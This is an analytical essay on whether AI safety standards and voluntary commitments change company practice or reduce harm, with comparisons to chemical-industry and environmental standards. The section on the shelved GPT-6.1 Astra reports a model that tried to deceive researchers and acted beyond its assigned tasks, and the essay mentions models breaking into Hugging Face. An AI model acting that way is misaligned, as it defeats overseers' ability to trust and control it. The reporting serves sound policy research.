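The risk of a refused filing in China or a $1 million fine in California gives companies a reason to follow a standard, but it does not show that they follow it or that following it makes their customers safer. Researchers know a fair amount about what AI companies publish, much less about how standards change their work, and almost nothing about whether the AI RMF or TC260's framework has reduced harm.

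### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Adopting a standard, publishing documents, changing practice and reducing harm are separate steps, and each can happen without the next. The travel company could announce that it uses the AI RMF and post a policy on its website while its engineers work as they did before. It could also add a new payment check that prevents no thefts because criminals have already switched methods.

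| Outcome | Evidence that would show it | What the travel company could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a standard | A survey with a known sample and a clear definition of "use", or a certificate | A statement that it follows the AI RMF |
| Publishing documents | The documents, compared with a fixed list of what they should contain | Its test report on hijacked payments |
| Changing practice | Records from before and after, and a reason to think the standard caused the difference | A launch it delayed because the failure rate was above its limit |
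| Reducing harm | Fewer or smaller losses than at similar companies without the standard | A fall in the number of customers who paid a stranger |

Most research on AI companies concerns the second row, because it requires only material that is public online. Studying the third row usually requires access to internal records, and studying the fourth also requires a good comparison, which is hard to find.

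### Why adopters are hard to compare with others

Comparing firms that adopted a standard with firms that did not can make the standard look effective when the adopters were already more careful. Suppose ten travel firms adopt a standard and ten do not, and a year later the adopters get two bookings in 1,000 wrong while the others get four wrong. If the rates were 2.2 and 4.4 before adoption, both groups improved by about 9% and the standard made no visible difference.

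Something like this probably happened with the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored how well the companies kept their promises. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business practices already fitted the commitments better.

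Companies in both the United States and China also help write the standards. They are unlikely to propose rules they would struggle to follow, so part of any standard describes what its drafters already did. A survey could then find high compliance on the day the standard came out, even though no company had changed its practices.

Finally, researchers have no comparison group of companies that the AI RMF hasn't influenced. Anyone can read it for free, and a company that has never claimed to use it may have copied much of it from a supplier's questionnaire.

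Researchers could make a better comparison by putting the same questions to model versions from before and after November 2025, when GB/T 45654 took effect. The result would still understate the standard's effect, because companies had known most of its numerical requirements since early 2024. Researchers could also compare developers just above and just below California's $500 million revenue threshold, but there are too few of them for useful statistics.

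### Who adopts the frameworks

#### The AI RMF

The most specific figure for use of the AI RMF comes from a survey that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ran less than a year after NIST published the framework. IAPP reported that 42% of respondents at organisations implementing AI said they used the AI RMF, and 28% said they used frameworks developed in-house. The infographic for IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024) shortens this to "42% utilize" the framework and omits whom the percentage covers, so it looks like a figure for organisations in general.

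Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a newer, lower figure from a 2025 survey of business leaders, which the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey. Asked which regulations and standards had influenced their organisations' decisions on responsible AI, 33% of respondents named the AI RMF, 36% named ISO/IEC 42001 and 60% named the European Union's data protection law. The survey had no respondents in China.

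The two figures do not show a decline from 42% to 33%, because the surveys had different respondents and different questions. The 2025 survey was also the first in its series to offer the AI RMF as an answer. Both surveys left respondents to decide what "use" and "influence" meant, so a company that had carried out all 72 subcategories would count the same as one that had only borrowed a definition of bias.

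A substantial minority of the companies surveyed therefore seem to know the AI RMF and draw on it, but we have no sound figure for how many follow it. A better survey would ask for something a company either has or lacks, such as an inventory of its AI systems with the date of the last update.

#### Reports under the Hiroshima process

Participation in the Hiroshima AI Process can be counted more exactly, because each participant submits a public report. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 25 reports in 2025 and 31 between June and September 2026.

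The growth is encouraging, but some of the new participants may have joined because the OECD made reporting easier between the two rounds by shortening the form. The OECD designed the 2026 version partly to attract small and medium-sized companies, and it has tick-boxes beside the written answers. The tick-boxes make it much easier to count how many organisations report a practice, but they also make it easier for an organisation to claim one.

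The participants are varied. An appendix in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2025 reports with their lengths. The report from Amazon has 23 pages, the one from the Japanese industrial group Hitachi has 18, and the one from ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, has 10. Each report gives readers a lot of information about how the company describes its work, but the reports can't be used to judge the whole industry, because nobody knows how many organisations could have reported and chose not to.

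*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's first analysis, covered 20 organisations. It helps identify which practices exist, but it cannot show that the code of conduct caused any of them, because a company that had tested its models for years would describe those tests in the same way as one that had started last month.

### What companies publish

#### Promises to the White House

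In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models, protecting model weights and reporting what the models can do. Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their colleagues.

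The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only two, Google and Inflection, showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none got full marks on all three indicators. The other five could therefore have had at most ten points between them out of a possible 48, or 20.8%.

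Scores were highest for marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because several companies that make no image or sound models got full marks. The eight companies that do make them still averaged 84%.

A zero means that a company didn't publish enough evidence, but it may be doing the work in private. That is quite likely for security, where published details could help a thief. The scores also have no baseline from before July 2023, so OpenAI might have scored 80% without promising anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require each company to report publicly, after six months, what it did differently because of them. These reports would take little work and would be the first direct evidence on whether commitments change what companies do.

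#### Transparency about models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, from the training data to the effects on users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found an average score of about 41 for 13 companies, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

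The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in transparency. As Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges, the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators and the first to include companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Individual cases are better evidence of a retreat. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

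The rise in 2024 is more informative about what gets companies to disclose more. That year, the researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Every company they had also scored in 2023 published something new, and on average companies disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators. So a direct request with a fixed list of questions can get companies to publish more, even when no law requires it. Some companies did not sustain the increase, and it doesn't show whether any of them changed how they train or test models.

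Wan and colleagues also found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that had not. The code may have raised their scores, or more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

#### Safety frameworks for frontier models

Frontier developers' own safety frameworks are the nearest thing to a standard for severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

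Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for such a young industry, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting practices that others already use.

The frameworks are weakest in the parts that matter most for holding a company to its word. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for risks not already listed. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a pause, which doesn't commit it to pausing. A few measure risk against what competitors do, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking a promise.

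Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the frameworks, but a company could test its models more or less carefully than its framework requires.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers practice, as far as outsiders can see it. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The institute openly campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, so the overall grade partly measures agreement with the institute. The index's specific findings about documents are easier to check and more useful than the overall grade.

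One of these findings is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. The same index reports that these four companies and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. A study that counted only pages would therefore have recorded an improvement, even though four of them had weakened or dropped their pledges.

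#### When publication is compulsory

A law that requires employers to publish audit results does not guarantee that they will. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit for bias, post a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

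That is a posting rate of under 5%, but the rate of compliance is unknown. The law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer that posted no report may have broken the law, may use no such tool, or may have judged its tool exempt because a recruiter makes the final decision. Neither the investigators nor a rejected applicant could tell which explanation applied.

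In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. California's and New York State's laws on frontier models leave a large developer less room to argue that it is exempt than the city's law does, because they set thresholds for computing power and revenue.

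### Whether practice changes

#### Chinese content rules

The best evidence that an AI standard changes products comes from China, where a provider must pass an assessment before it launches a public chatbot. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), 302 generative AI services had completed registration by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total had reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Hundreds of companies have therefore prepared the test results and attachments that the assessment requires. CAC does not publish how many applications it has rejected, so the totals don't show how difficult the assessment is.

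In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did.

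The gap is far too large to be chance, but the standard may not account for all of it. Chinese developers train on text from a censored internet, and they had good reasons to avoid political trouble long before TC260 set a pass rate. The research compares companies in two countries rather than the same company before and after a rule. Good evidence supports the broader claim that Chinese law and political pressure together shape the models' answers.

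Whether this reduces harm depends on what a person counts as harm. A historian will regard a refusal to discuss a protest as a loss, though a Chinese official may regard it as a success. A more interesting test of the standard would be a similar comparison for the entries that most people would agree are harmful, such as leaks of personal information or bad medical advice, but nobody has published one.

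The evidence is quite different for severe risks, where the Chinese guidance is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and gave all three an F for risk assessment. Z.ai had not published one even though it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under its former name Zhipu, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Those commitments called for a published framework by February 2025.

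Exceptions include the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which publishes its tests for severe risks, and Alibaba, which the institute considered more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The index closed three months before Framework 3.0 came out, so it cannot show whether Chinese companies have responded to the framework's entry on models that deceive evaluators.

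Comparing how Chinese companies treat different risks is more revealing than comparing China with the United States. These companies produce thousands of test questions about illegal content but publish almost nothing about biological weapons. The most obvious difference is that the authorities require companies to address illegal content and only recommend that they address biological weapons.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

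On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

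OpenAI tested a model it wanted to sell, then held it back. This is clearly a change in practice, and it is also what the AI RMF recommends.

But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told reporters that the model fell short of the company's own standards, and no public account mentions NIST, TC260 or any other outside standard as a reason. A company with its own limits and tests could have reached the same decision if the AI RMF had never existed.

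Standards may have had an indirect influence. California law requires OpenAI to follow the safety framework it publishes, so releasing a model that failed the framework's tests could have been illegal. The company was also under unusual scrutiny, two months after its models had broken into Hugging Face. It had commercial reasons too, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product and OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra instead, which it had released earlier that month. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors mattered.

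Outsiders also hear about such cases selectively, because a company has more reason to announce that it held back an unsafe model than that it released one that narrowly failed. To learn how strict OpenAI's requirements are, a reviewer would need the test results of the models that passed, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November. The reviewer would also want to know who could have overruled the decision. In July, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group.

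The decision is good evidence that a company's internal standards can stop a launch. It would be better evidence that national standards can do so if the company had lacked strong standards of its own and had cited the national provision that led to its decision.

### Whether harm falls

#### What AI incidents show so far

In the AI Index survey, 25% of respondents credited their responsible AI policies with fewer incidents, up from 17% the year before. But the share of organisations reporting any incident was 8% in both years, and among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Many of the respondents who saw a benefit must therefore have worked at organisations that recorded no incidents, so they cannot have measured the improvement very well.

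Public incident counts are no better for this purpose. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, which collects cases mainly from the press, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Many more people used AI in 2025, and journalists paid it more attention, so the rise doesn't show that standards failed. Nobody collects the numbers researchers would need to judge a standard, which are incidents per million uses at companies that follow it and at similar companies that do not.

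#### The chemical industry and ISO 14001

Other industries have had voluntary standards for longer, and the harm those industries cause is easier to measure. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members of the industry's main association promised to follow the programme's codes on safety and pollution. In its early years the programme had no outside audits and no real penalties.

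*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the emissions that plants had to report to the US government. Members did not cut their pollution faster than the others, and there was some evidence that they cut it more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

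Membership may have improved a company's reputation regardless of what it did, which reduced the pressure to do anything. That is more plausible than writing a safety code making a factory dirtier. Heavy polluters also had the most to gain from joining. The first companies to adopt a standard are therefore not always the most eager to improve, and simply comparing adopters with other companies can overstate or understate the standard's effect.

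ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, is a process standard like ISO/IEC 42001, but it has a better record. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers controlled for past emissions, past violations and the reasons a facility might seek certification.

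This is the most encouraging result for process standards, because certifying management practices seems to have reduced a physical harm. ISO 14001 probably did better than Responsible Care partly because outside auditors check compliance, though the two programmes also differed in other ways. The comparison with AI is imperfect because many AI harms go unrecorded, whereas sensors can measure factory emissions, and because language models change much more in a year than factories do.

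#### Who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence that an audit's design matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there already had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned those factories' auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked.

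Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Factories were assigned to the new system at random, so the difference cannot come from more motivated factories choosing better auditors.

This is relevant to AI because the developer usually chooses and pays its outside assessor and may control what the assessor can publish. It also suggests that requiring a "third-party audit" is too vague. A standard could specify who assigns the auditor, who pays the auditor and who repeats a sample of the tests.

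### Whether standards only produce paperwork

Critics who say that standards mainly produce documents can point to plenty of evidence. Frontier developers wrote longer frameworks while weakening their pledges, and chemical companies that signed a code did no better than those that had not. Documents are also easy to produce and easy for managers to count, and filling in templates takes engineers' time away from testing. AI may make this worse, because a language model can fill in all 72 subcategories of the AI RMF in an afternoon without any information about the system being described.

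The usual reply is that documentation has uses that appear only later. A standard gives buyers, journalists and judges a shared idea of what a careful developer does, so they can notice what is missing. Outsiders could tell that four companies had weakened their pledges because the old pledges were in writing. Before there were frameworks, a developer that lowered its standards left no record of the change. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private risk reports only because the company had written both.

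A developer's documents can also be used as evidence against it. If the travel company had launched its assistant even though it exceeded the company's own limit for hijacked payments, a bank or a prosecutor would have a much stronger case than if the company had never set a limit. This gives the company a reason to keep to the limit, but also a reason not to write one down. The low scores Stelling and colleagues gave for risk tolerance are what one would expect if lawyers were advising developers not to write limits down.

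The reply depends on somebody eventually comparing the document with what happened. In *Working Law* (2016), a book on American employment discrimination, the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how this can go wrong. Employers responded to civil rights law with policies, training and complaint procedures. Over time, judges came to accept these as a sign of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Paperwork is then worse than useless, because it protects the company from people the company has harmed.

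A safe harbour for AI could have the same result if a court accepted extensive paperwork as "substantial compliance" with NIST's Generative AI Profile. A court could prevent this by asking for the test logs as well as the policy. The first cases under California's and New York's frontier laws may show which approach courts take. If a prosecutor wins by showing that a company skipped tests promised in its published framework, the framework will have worked as its defenders hope, whereas a company winning by showing that it had a framework would support the critics.
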